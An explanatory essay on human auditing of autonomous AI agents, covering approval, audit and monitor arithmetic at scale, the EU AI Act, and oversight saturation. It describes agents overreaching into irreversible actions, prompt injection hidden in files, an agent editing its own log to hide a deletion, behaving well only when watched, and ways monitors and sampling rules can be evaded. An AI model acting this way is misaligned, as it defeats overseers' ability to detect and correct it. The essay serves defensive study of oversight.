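# Human auditing and correction of autonomous AI agents as a security measure, and its limits at scale

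## What human auditing and correction of AI agents is, and what it is meant to secure

Human auditing and correction of AI agents is a security measure in which people examine what autonomous AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools (files, code, messages, payments) towards a goal, without instructions for each step. Businesses and private users now give agents a lot of work, from writing software to everyday errands. A common reassurance is that this stays safe as long as people keep it under control, because they can audit and correct what the agents do.

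*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions "without a human approving each action". Under that definition, a system that needs a person to approve every action is not an agent. Security therefore has to come from people reviewing some of the agent's actions at some point, with a remedy available. A small case shows when they can review actions and what remedies they have.

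### One deletion, from request to repair

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a large folder named "exports_old", which nobody has opened for a year, and prepares to delete it. The folder holds the only live copies of two years of invoices.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the deletion waits until a person approves it. The manager gets a request naming the folder and can refuse. Refusal is the easiest correction, since nothing has happened yet, but it depends on what information the request includes and how carefully she reads it. If this is the fortieth request of the morning, she may well approve it without reading it properly. This decline in attention when someone has to approve many similar requests is usually called approval fatigue. She may also have switched on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking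 each time, in which case she gets no request at all.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can correct it by stopping it. If the agent is deleting one folder on a fast disk, the deletion finishes before the person can read about it, so stopping the agent comes too late. Stopping it helps more when harm accumulates. If the agent is deleting forty folders, stopping it after the third saves the other thirty-seven.

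An audit is a review, after an agent has acted, of the record of what it did. Correction is any step that stops, reverses or repairs an agent's action, or changes the agent so that the action does not recur. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of invoices, and an employee finds the deletion in the log the next day. She can reverse it by restoring a backup. If the backup has expired, she can only repair the damage, for example by collecting copies of the invoices from customers. To prevent another such deletion, someone can withdraw the agent's permission to delete, rewrite its standing instructions, or ask the developer to retrain the underlying model, but these changes do not recover invoices already lost.

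In programming, a pull request is a proposed change to a code base that waits for review before anyone merges it. The reviewer examines finished work, as an auditor would, but does so before the work takes effect, so rejecting it is enough to correct any problem. Much of the work agents do, such as sending an email to a customer, takes effect immediately, without a pause for review.

### The dangers behind the same log entry

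The agent in this example deleted the folder by mistake. The same log entry could have other causes, and the reviewer's job varies greatly with the cause.

Plain error is the mildest problem that auditing is meant to catch. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anyone who read the accounts could see these errors, but the discounts that employees talked Claude into show how easily error can become manipulation.

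Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. For example, a manager asks an agent to free space on one drive, and the agent, finding too little there, also clears a second drive it can access. Each command may look competent, so a reviewer who does not know the assignment cannot detect the overreach. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, and argue that an organisation deploying agents can no longer call such harm unforeseeable.

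Outsiders can also plant instructions for an agent, a technique known as prompt injection. SC Media's *Ramin Farassat on how Menlo Security is securing AI agents*, an interview with a security vendor, describes instructions hidden in web pages, files and even images, which a person would never notice but an agent reads and acts on. In the office example, a document on the drive might contain an invisible instruction to delete the folder. The log would record that the agent opened the document and then deleted the folder. The reviewer would have to connect the two events herself, and she would see nothing odd when she opened the document.

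Finally, an agent might pursue aims that neither its user nor its developer gave it. How often this happens is an empirical question, but it matters for auditing because the agent that produced the record may be working against the person who reads it. An agent with write access to its own log could leave out the deletion or give a plausible reason for it. A well-made planted instruction could cause an agent to do the same. And if an agent behaves well only while people are examining it, retraining may look successful when it has failed.

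### The claim as a chain of conditions

Audit and correction protect someone from a harmful action only if all of the following are true of that action:

1. The action is in the record, or in the request or display that a person sees.
2. Someone examines it.
3. That person recognises it as harmful.
4. They do so in time.
5. They have the authority and the means to act.
6. The correction holds.

The probability that people successfully correct a harmful action is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. In a hypothetical case where every step succeeds nine times in ten, the product is 0.9 to the sixth power, about 0.53, so nearly half of the harmful actions go uncorrected. The product also cannot exceed the lowest of the six probabilities. Suppose reviewers look at only 5 per cent of the harmful actions. Even if the other five steps never fail, people correct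 only 5 per cent of those actions.

Two of these steps are measured by coverage, the share of an agent's actions that a reviewer examines, and the detection rate, the share of examined harmful actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful. Strictly, the chain needs the share of *harmful* actions that are examined, which equals coverage only if the reviewer samples at random. Good preselection raises this share above coverage, while concealment by the agent lowers it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose a compressed version of the chain, Coverage × Detection × Remediation, as a crude but usable measure for organisations that have nothing better.

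Neither product accounts for false alarms, which are harmless actions that a reviewer flags as harmful. A manager who refuses every request has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but the agent can then do no work. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding rate of false alarms.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system and treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. First, she has causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work would not give her this power. Second, she has epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about what is happening, what could go wrong and what she could do about it. Third, she has self-control,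 meaning she can decide what to do and follow through, which a person dulled by an uneventful shift may be unable to do. Fourth, she has fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

Much of this maps onto the chain. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority and means, and epistemic access covers recognition and some of the steps before it. The four conditions also help explain why an examiner with the right log entry in front of her might still let it pass. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must also check that the hiring software is fair, but who can fix an unfair result only by inviting candidates who look weaker. A team leader who reviews an agent's code and also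 answers for the delivery date faces much the same conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interface design and concedes that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

But the conditions for effective oversight apply to the overseer, who can meet all of them while seeing only one action in a thousand. Sterz and colleagues do list time pressure as a factor that weakens oversight and preselection of outputs as one that helps. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but they don't specify how much a given setting needs, which would be the most useful thing to know for agents.

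### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood argue that writers on AI use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, which lets organisations claim more safety than they have. They reserve "control" for operational measures that work before or during an action and aim to prevent failure, such as withdrawing an agent's permission to delete folders, which needs no person present. They use "oversight" for measures that belong to management and policy or come after the fact, such as reading the agent's log the next day. Oversight often works by detecting and remedying failures, or by giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Live monitoring fits this distinction a little awkwardly, since they discuss it as an active form of oversight that triggers a control when the person watching intervenes.

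Oversight can prevent harm only through some control. An auditor who notices a run of risky deletions, for example, has prevented nothing until somebody changes a permission or a setting.

Manheim and Homewood argue that each arrangement also has preconditions. A person in the loop whose job is to approve a predetermined result only makes an automated process look supervised. A person on the loop helps only if she understands what the system is doing and can act before the harm occurs. Nobody supervises a car's fuel injection in real time, for example. Review after the fact works well where actions are easy to reverse, as when a bank catches a fraudulent transaction in time to undo it. Where the action is irreversible, review can still teach or deter, but it cannot undo the loss. All of these arrangements depend on the ability to detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood doubt exists everywhere.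 They argue that real-time oversight of code changes by language models is "not meaningful" because even the people developing a complex system often do not understand what a change will do.

That last judgement is harsh on a practice that many software teams rely on, and the paper supports it with argument, not measurements. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is supervised. Saying that there is a human in the loop does not prove supervision. The person making the claim has to name the risk, the method and how the method could fail.

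### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. This category depends on what a system is for, and covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product legislation, as well as systems that serve the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment or education. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

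Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system in a safe state. Finally, she must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This is a modest requirement, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because the list omits exhaustion, poor motivation and several other biases that do similar damage.

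Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support. For biometric identification, Article 14(5), in the copy of the law that DATUREX publishes, also bars the organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where the rule would be disproportionate under the law.

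Article 14 deals fairly well with three parts of the chain, namely recognition, authority and means. It does not set what share of outputs someone must examine, or how quickly. It is also hard to tell when a provider has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards are still lacking for when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer recognises her own automation bias.

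Article 14 currently has two further limits when applied to agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk ones. The article would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but very likely not one that tidies a shared drive. Gardhouse and colleagues also judge the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

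The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the new Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since its adoption, according to the online edition *Article 14*.

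### Whether such rules can do harm

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can reliably do the overseeing, which the research does not support. If the human check does not work, he concludes, requiring it gives everyone a false sense of security, and agencies adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

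In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk, as long as they kept their own discretion. That requirement eased the court's concerns about the tool without changing it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score may inform only sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it, but if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then the concerns about its accuracy fully apply.

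He adds that human oversight lets an agency praise an algorithm's precision and, when challenged, describe it as only an aid to a human decision. When something goes wrong, a front-line employee who had little say in the design is blamed. A vendor of AI agents could similarly claim that its product is safe because a person approves the risky steps, while also claiming that the product is so good that the person need not look closely.

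The usual defence of human oversight is that a named overseer is at least accountable for the outcome, so an injured party knows whom to ask. Such accountability is needed. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can establish that an agent existed and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, and they propose registering every agent to an identified legal person. Sterz and colleagues warn against abandoning human oversight before anyone has made clear what effective oversight would be.

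However, this reply works only if the overseer can be responsible for the outcome, which on their own analysis requires the power, knowledge and self-control to affect it. An overseer who lacks these becomes the scapegoat Green describes. Accountability can also discourage the detection it should encourage. Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report each time she overrides a system may decide not to override it. Holding someone accountable also does not recover the invoices, although the prospect of being held accountable may lead an employer to keep better backups.

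Green's argument applies only partly to AI agents. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific decision, so his argument concerns approval of decisions and mostly does not address audits of the record. His remedy, institutional oversight, even looks a little like an audit done in advance. Before using an algorithm, an agency must justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval.

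### The dispute among practitioners in 2026

The security industry is divided over human approval, and in August 2026 trade publications reported opposing views from the same conference, Black Hat. SiliconANGLE ran the headline *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026). Twelve days later, TechTarget published *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), which noted that enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

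Security professionals at the RSAC conference in March disagreed about whether to keep humans in the loop. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Francis deSouza, chief operating officer and president of security products at Google Cloud, who called a human in the loop on many defence processes "too slow when you have an agentic attack". Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said it was not a long-term solution for operations at scale, and that her field relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal had already removed the human step in some cases where it had high confidence in the automation. But Erez Yalon of the security firm Checkmarx thought most organisations were too immature to remove people, and David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defences today.

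These speakers were discussing agents that defend networks against attackers, where seconds matter. An agent that tidies files can usually wait for an answer, so being "too slow" is less of a problem there, but Smith's point about scale is more applicable. Google Cloud also sells security products, which is a reason for some caution about its forecast but doesn't refute it.

A middle position keeps human reviewers but does not rely on them alone. *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, contrasts a reviewer who reads 10 outputs a day closely with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. It calls human oversight essential but also recommends controls outside the model's instructions, including fixed rules and monitors. A monitor is an AI system or program that scores another system's actions and blocks them or flags them for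 a person. Scalable oversight is the wider research field on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk offered IT Brew a test for when a person can stop overseeing an AI. Every decision the AI makes is logged, a human judges whether they would have made the same one, and the rate of agreement is tracked as it climbs towards 100 per cent. This gives a measurable criterion, whereas the other speakers rely on conviction. But a reviewer who sees the AI's decision first may agree because she has seen it, so she would have to make her own decision beforehand. The agreement rate also counts all decisions equally. An agent that agrees with its reviewer 99 times in 100 may differ from her on something as minor as a file name or as serious as whether to delete the folder with the invoices.

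## The arithmetic of reviewing many agents with few people

Suppose that every action is on record, and that reviewers always have the authority to act and make corrections that hold. Of the six conditions for a successful correction, what remains comes down to three quantities: coverage s, the detection rate d, and c, the chance that a correction comes in time once a reviewer has recognised the harm. If reviewers pick actions at random and every harmful action does the same damage, then

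share of harm prevented = s × d × c.

This formula is optimistic, since logs have gaps and corrections sometimes fail, but it still shows how the number of agents matters.

### A company with 200 agents

The figures in this example are assumed, not measured. A company runs 200 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as deleting a folder or emailing a customer. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge an action, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful.

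The agents then take 4,000 consequential actions an hour, of which 0.4 are harmful, or one every two and a half hours. Reading all 4,000 takes 2,000 minutes, so requiring approval for every action occupies 33 reviewers with no idle time. Running the agents day and night takes about 100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who recognise 60 per cent of the harmful actions they see (d = 0.6, also an assumption, since measured detection rates vary a lot with the task) still let 40 per cent through.

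Few companies will hire 100 people for this, so suppose one person reads a random 1 per cent of the actions. That is 40 actions an hour, which take her 20 minutes of each hour to read. She catches 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0024 harmful actions an hour, or one in about 417 hours, during which about 167 harmful actions take place. She spends 139 hours reading for each one she catches. If catching harmful actions is the only purpose, random review pays for itself only when the average harmful action does more damage than 139 hours of her wages.

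A recurring fault can escape review many times before anyone catches it. Each occurrence has a 0.6 per cent chance of being both sampled and recognised, so the probability that n occurrences all escape is 0.994 to the power n. This probability falls to one half only after about 115 occurrences.

With a fixed staff, coverage falls in inverse proportion to the number of agents. One reviewer working without pause reads 120 actions an hour, which is 3 per cent of what 200 agents do and 0.3 per cent of what 2,000 do. She finds about one harmful action every 139 hours in both cases, but she misses ten times as many with 2,000 agents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) derives the same result for any institution with a fixed review capacity: if demand grows at a steady rate and the backlog is to stay bounded, the share of demand admitted to review must fall towards zero at that rate. Reading faster does not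 help much. A reviewer who halves her time per action doubles s, but she gains nothing if d halves as well.

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, calculates it by dividing the average interval at which a machine needs attention by the average time the operator spends on it each time. If an agent needs 30 seconds of attention every 180 seconds, the fan-out is six. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots, a similar number. But a robot operator can send one command to a whole group, so the effort grows more slowly than the number of robots. The nearest equivalent for a reviewer is to approve a class of actions with one rule, but then nobody reads the individual actions.

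### Waiting for a decision

In practice, one reviewer can't review for six agents at once, because requests arrive unevenly. The simplest model is the M/M/1 queue, which has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their average. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. The table applies this formula to a reviewer who can handle 120 requests an hour.

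| Requests an hour | Agents | Reviewer busy | Mean time to a decision | Decided within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 83% | 3 minutes | 81% |
| 114 | 5.7 | 95% | 10 minutes | 39% |
| 119 | 5.95 | 99% | 60 minutes | 8% |
| 120 | 6 | 100% | grows without limit | falls towards 0 |

The last column gives c for a reviewer on the loop if an action becomes irreversible five minutes after the agent takes it. A 14 per cent increase in requests halves c.

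An operator who is free most of the time can still receive several alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning study, estimated that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but cautioned that these averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Variation in review times makes waits longer still. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model people who check AI output. They use a standard result that the average wait before a review starts is proportional to 1 + C², where C², the squared coefficient of variation, is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. In the M/M/1 model, C² is 1, and the wait at 100 requests an hour is 2.5 minutes. If a few hard cases raise C² to 3 while the mean stays at 30 seconds, the wait doubles to 5 minutes.

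Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that reviewers miss and later have to repair themselves. In one example, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. But because a few tasks come back needing hours of repairs, tasks wait longer than under manual work unless the team is already heavily loaded.

In the paper's model, a sensible reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk exceeds a threshold, equal to the value of her time divided by the product of her skill at checking and the loss from an escaped error. As the queue grows, her time becomes more valuable because everything behind the draft has to wait, so the threshold rises. With the parameters chosen in the paper, a shift towards riskier drafts moved the threshold from about 0.11 to 0.33, so she passed drafts unread even when they had almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error. Coverage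 falls in this model because attention is scarce, not because she is lazy or biased, and it falls just as the work becomes more dangerous.

Two features of real offices make the queueing result less severe. First, reviewers can share one queue, which shortens waits a great deal. With 34 reviewers sharing the company's 4,000 requests an hour, a request would wait about 40 seconds on average before someone started on it. But sharing does not reduce the number of reviewers needed, and each would be reading 98 per cent of the time. Second, agents that must wait for approval stop making new requests, so the queue cannot grow forever. The agents sit idle instead. With one reviewer for all 200, each agent would complete 0.6 consequential actions an hour instead of 20, and the delay would soon lead someone to propose automatic approval.

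### Delay, and actions that can be undone

When an agent does not wait for review, the harm from a fault grows with the time taken to stop it. Suppose an agent takes one consequential action every three minutes, and a fault makes all of them harmful. It will take about three harmful actions if it is stopped after ten minutes, and 480 if it is stopped after a day. If all 200 agents share the fault, the totals are about 667 and 96,000.

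The stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends that shutdown pass down to every sub-agent, and that agents stop by themselves after a set time.

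Reviewers have more time to correct an action that can be reversed. If the company can restore a deleted folder for 30 days, a reviewer who finds the deletion the next morning is still in time, and c is close to 1. The folder still has to be restored, and if the work of repair amounts to a fraction k of the original damage, the share of harm prevented becomes s × d × c × (1 − k). At 15 minutes per restoration, one day's 480 deletions take 120 hours to undo, which is a lot of work but much better than losing the folders. An audit the next day cannot unsend an email, so c is zero for the message itself.

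This suggests reserving approval for irreversible actions. If they make up 5 per cent of the total (another assumption), the company has 200 to approve each hour, which keeps two reviewers busy 83 per cent of the time. That workload is manageable, and the other 3,800 actions can go to audit. But the plan depends on sorting the actions correctly. Deleting "exports_old", for example, could be misclassified as reversible if nobody has noticed that the backup has expired. At 2,000 agents, the same plan takes about 17 reviewers with no idle time, so it reduces the staff needed per agent, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of agents.

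### False flags when harm is rare

A company can also use a monitor to screen all 4,000 actions and send only suspicious ones to people. If the monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones, it flags 0.38 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones each hour, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real. If a person needs 10 minutes to investigate a flag, each hour's flags take 404 minutes to investigate, which is enough work for almost seven reviewers.

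The work now takes seven reviewers instead of 33, and each flag gets twenty times the attention. But the job is dispiriting, because each reviewer sees a real case only about once in 18 hours of work. The workload also still grows in proportion to the number of agents, so 2,000 agents would need 67 reviewers.

People tend to overlook how strongly rarity affects such results, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) gives a medical example: if 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99 per cent accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the general formula. The share of flags that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of harmful actions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, the result depends mainly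 on f. In the example, half of the flags would be real only if false alarms fell to about 1 in 10,000 harmless actions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about systems that watch computer networks, arguing that the false-alarm rate limits their performance. A company might therefore do well to accept a monitor that misses more harmful actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. At 80 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms, a single reviewer could investigate every flag, though this would take nearly three quarters of her time.

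Measured performance does not suggest that the assumed monitor is unrealistically bad. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88 per cent of the time, yet raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of runs were attacks. Human auditors also raise many false alerts. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates from their flags on transcripts of AI research that only 1.6 per cent of flags would be correct if 1 per cent of the work were sabotaged. In ordinary network security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to true attacks, even though software had already picked out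 the alerts as suspicious.

### What an audit can measure

Besides trying to catch each harmful action, reviewers can estimate how often harm occurs, so that the company can decide whether to keep using the agents, restrict them or have them fixed. A small staff can be enough for this estimate.

If a reviewer examines n random actions and finds none harmful, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of harmful actions is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At that rate, a sample of n actions would have a 5 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. For small p, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Finding no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000 therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below 1 in 1,000.

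The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action she sees. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding zero events does not establish safety, and tells them to consider how thorough the search for harm was as well as how many patients took part. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of bad actions (d = 0.6), the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. To claim a rate "below 1 in 1,000", she must then review 5,000 actions and find no bad ones, which takes about 42 hours at 30 seconds each.

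The calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents, so the same 42 hours would be enough for 200 agents or 200,000, as long as the sample is random and the reviewer's detection rate is known. Estimating a rate therefore scales better than approving each action, which takes more time as the number of actions grows.

As a company adds agents, it may well need a more precise estimate of the rate of harmful actions, even though the precision of an estimate does not depend on the size of the fleet. A rate of 1 in 1,000 allows up to 4 harmful actions an hour with 200 agents, and up to 4,000 an hour with 200,000. If the company can tolerate only a fixed number of harmful actions an hour, then with ten times as many agents it must show that the rate is ten times lower, which takes a sample ten times larger.

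False alarms distort the estimate even more than misses do. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives, corrects an observed rate q for both. It estimates the true rate as (q − f)/(d − f), where f is the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Suppose she wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions and the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. She will flag about 1.006 per cent of her sample, and almost all of those flags will be false. If the company believes her false-alarm rate is 0.9 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the formula will give a rate of harm about 18 times too high. So when harm is rare, an auditor has to recheck every flag in the sample more slowly, until hardly any false ones remain.

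Random samples are also likely to miss rare disasters. An action that occurs once in a million actions and bankrupts the company has about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A low average rate of harmful actions is not very reassuring if most of the expected damage comes from such cases.

Sampling can also miss faults that appear only under special conditions. An agent might go wrong only when a web page contains a planted instruction, or only on the last day of the quarter, and a sample taken under other conditions would not show the fault. Even under the same conditions, a fault may appear in some runs and not in others. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran the same agent tasks repeatedly and found one that caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would show no damage seven times in eight, and eight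 runs in a row would show none about a third of the time. Many other tasks showed no damage in 8 runs, but that result is compatible with a true damage rate as high as 36.9 per cent.

Reviewers can extrapolate somewhat beyond the sample they test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. The largest observed probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and the paper uses this pattern to forecast risks at up to a thousand times the tested volume. This method gets more information from a sample than counting failures does. It presumably works less well when deployment brings kinds of situations that the test queries did not include, and planted instructions often create such situations.

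### Random and risk-based sampling

A reviewer can catch more harm by concentrating on the riskiest kinds of action than by sampling at random. Suppose deletions, payments and messages to new addresses make up 5 per cent of the company's actions, or 200 an hour, but contain 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If she spends her 120 reviews an hour on these, she examines 48 per cent of all harmful actions, sixteen times the 3 per cent she would examine with a random sample.

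The gain depends on how well the selection separates harmful actions from harmless ones, and an agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the target of 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

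But risk-based sampling misses whatever the selection rule leaves out. In the example, a fifth of the harmful actions are in classes that nobody reads, and an attacker who learns the rule can plant instructions that lead to actions in those classes. The rate of harm in a risk-based sample is also higher than the rate for the whole fleet, so it overstates the problem unless the auditor knows each action's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

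Adding random reviews to targeted ones reduces coverage only slightly. If the reviewer gives 12 of her 120 hourly reviews to random actions, her coverage of harmful actions falls from 48 per cent to about 43, and the random sample reaches 5,000 in just over 17 days of continuous operation, with other reviewers covering the remaining shifts. A simulation of reviews in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, also favours a mixture. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares reviewing only the cases that an AI system flags with reviewing those plus an ordinary selection, which can still find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI's detection of errors fell from 100 to 60 per cent, the number of jurisdictions that met the target dropped from 21 to 17 with flagged cases alone, and from 27 to 25 with both.

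An auditor can also estimate what a monitor misses by sampling only the actions it has let through. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calculates sample sizes for audits of such an excluded pool, and they become very large when harm is rare. The monitor in the example misses 0.02 harmful actions an hour among some 3,960 it does not flag, about 1 in 200,000. To confirm a rate that low from a clean sample, a reviewer with d = 0.6 would have to read about a million actions, which takes more than 8,000 hours. Planting 100 harmful actions of known kinds and counting how many the monitor flags takes much less time. If it flags 95, its detection rate for those kinds is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. The test does not measure how well the monitor detects kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

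### When faults are shared

Most of these calculations assume that harmful actions occur independently, but copies of one model can fail together. An average of 0.4 harmful actions an hour could mean one isolated error every two and a half hours, or nothing for 500 hours and then one harmful action from each of the 200 agents at once. In the second case, an auditor who samples a week from the quiet period will find no harmful actions. Her 5,000 sampled actions are equivalent to far fewer independent observations, so applying the rule of three will make her much too confident.

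A shared fault is also easier to correct. A 1 per cent sample with d = 0.6 has about a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one of those 200 actions, and repairing the common fault can protect every copy. If the 200 actions came from unrelated faults, each catch would let reviewers repair only one fault.

Reviewers can also share faults with each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey statistics in which n reviewers whose misses have a correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones. The paper cites a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, not auditing agents, so the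 figure is only a rough guide.

An audit catches less when the auditor shares faults with the agent it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some faults get past every system built on the same components, while the rest get past each system independently. Adding more auditors of the same kind removes the second group but not the first. In their example, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. They assume that 90 per cent of the auditor's misses have a cause in common with the audited agent, and that the team reports what it finds 60 per cent of the time. Such an audit surfaces 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. They did not measure these values, so the result illustrates a mechanism but does not estimate how actual audits perform.

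A human reviewer shares no software with the agent, which is a good reason to keep one, but that doesn't make her independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists later explained such results by noting that some inputs are hard for everyone. A well-disguised harmful action may likewise fool both the monitor and the reviewer, so multiplying the monitor's 0.95 by the reviewer's 0.6 to get 0.57 for the pair is probably too optimistic for the hard cases.

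### Oversight saturation

The quantities s, d and c also depend on each other. A longer queue lowers c directly, and it can also lead reviewers to skip some actions and skim others, which lowers s and d. Reid and colleagues call the result "oversight saturation". In their account, agents act faster and on a greater scale than overseers can follow, and the activity compounds with the number of agents. Automation bias and approval fatigue then weaken the overseers' scrutiny. Some reviewers disengage, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the work. Oversight can weaken unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through, because approvals still arrive on time.

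Reid and colleagues' main remedy is a maximum load per reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. The organisation tracks how long requests have been queued, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, it must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the 200-agent company, a limit of 100 requests an hour per reviewer would raise the number of reviewers needed for full approval from 33 to 40. Reid and colleagues also want automated policy to handle low-risk, reversible actions, and reviewers to be able to stop agents and roll back their work. Under their proposal, people would keep making some of the decisions themselves to stay in practice.

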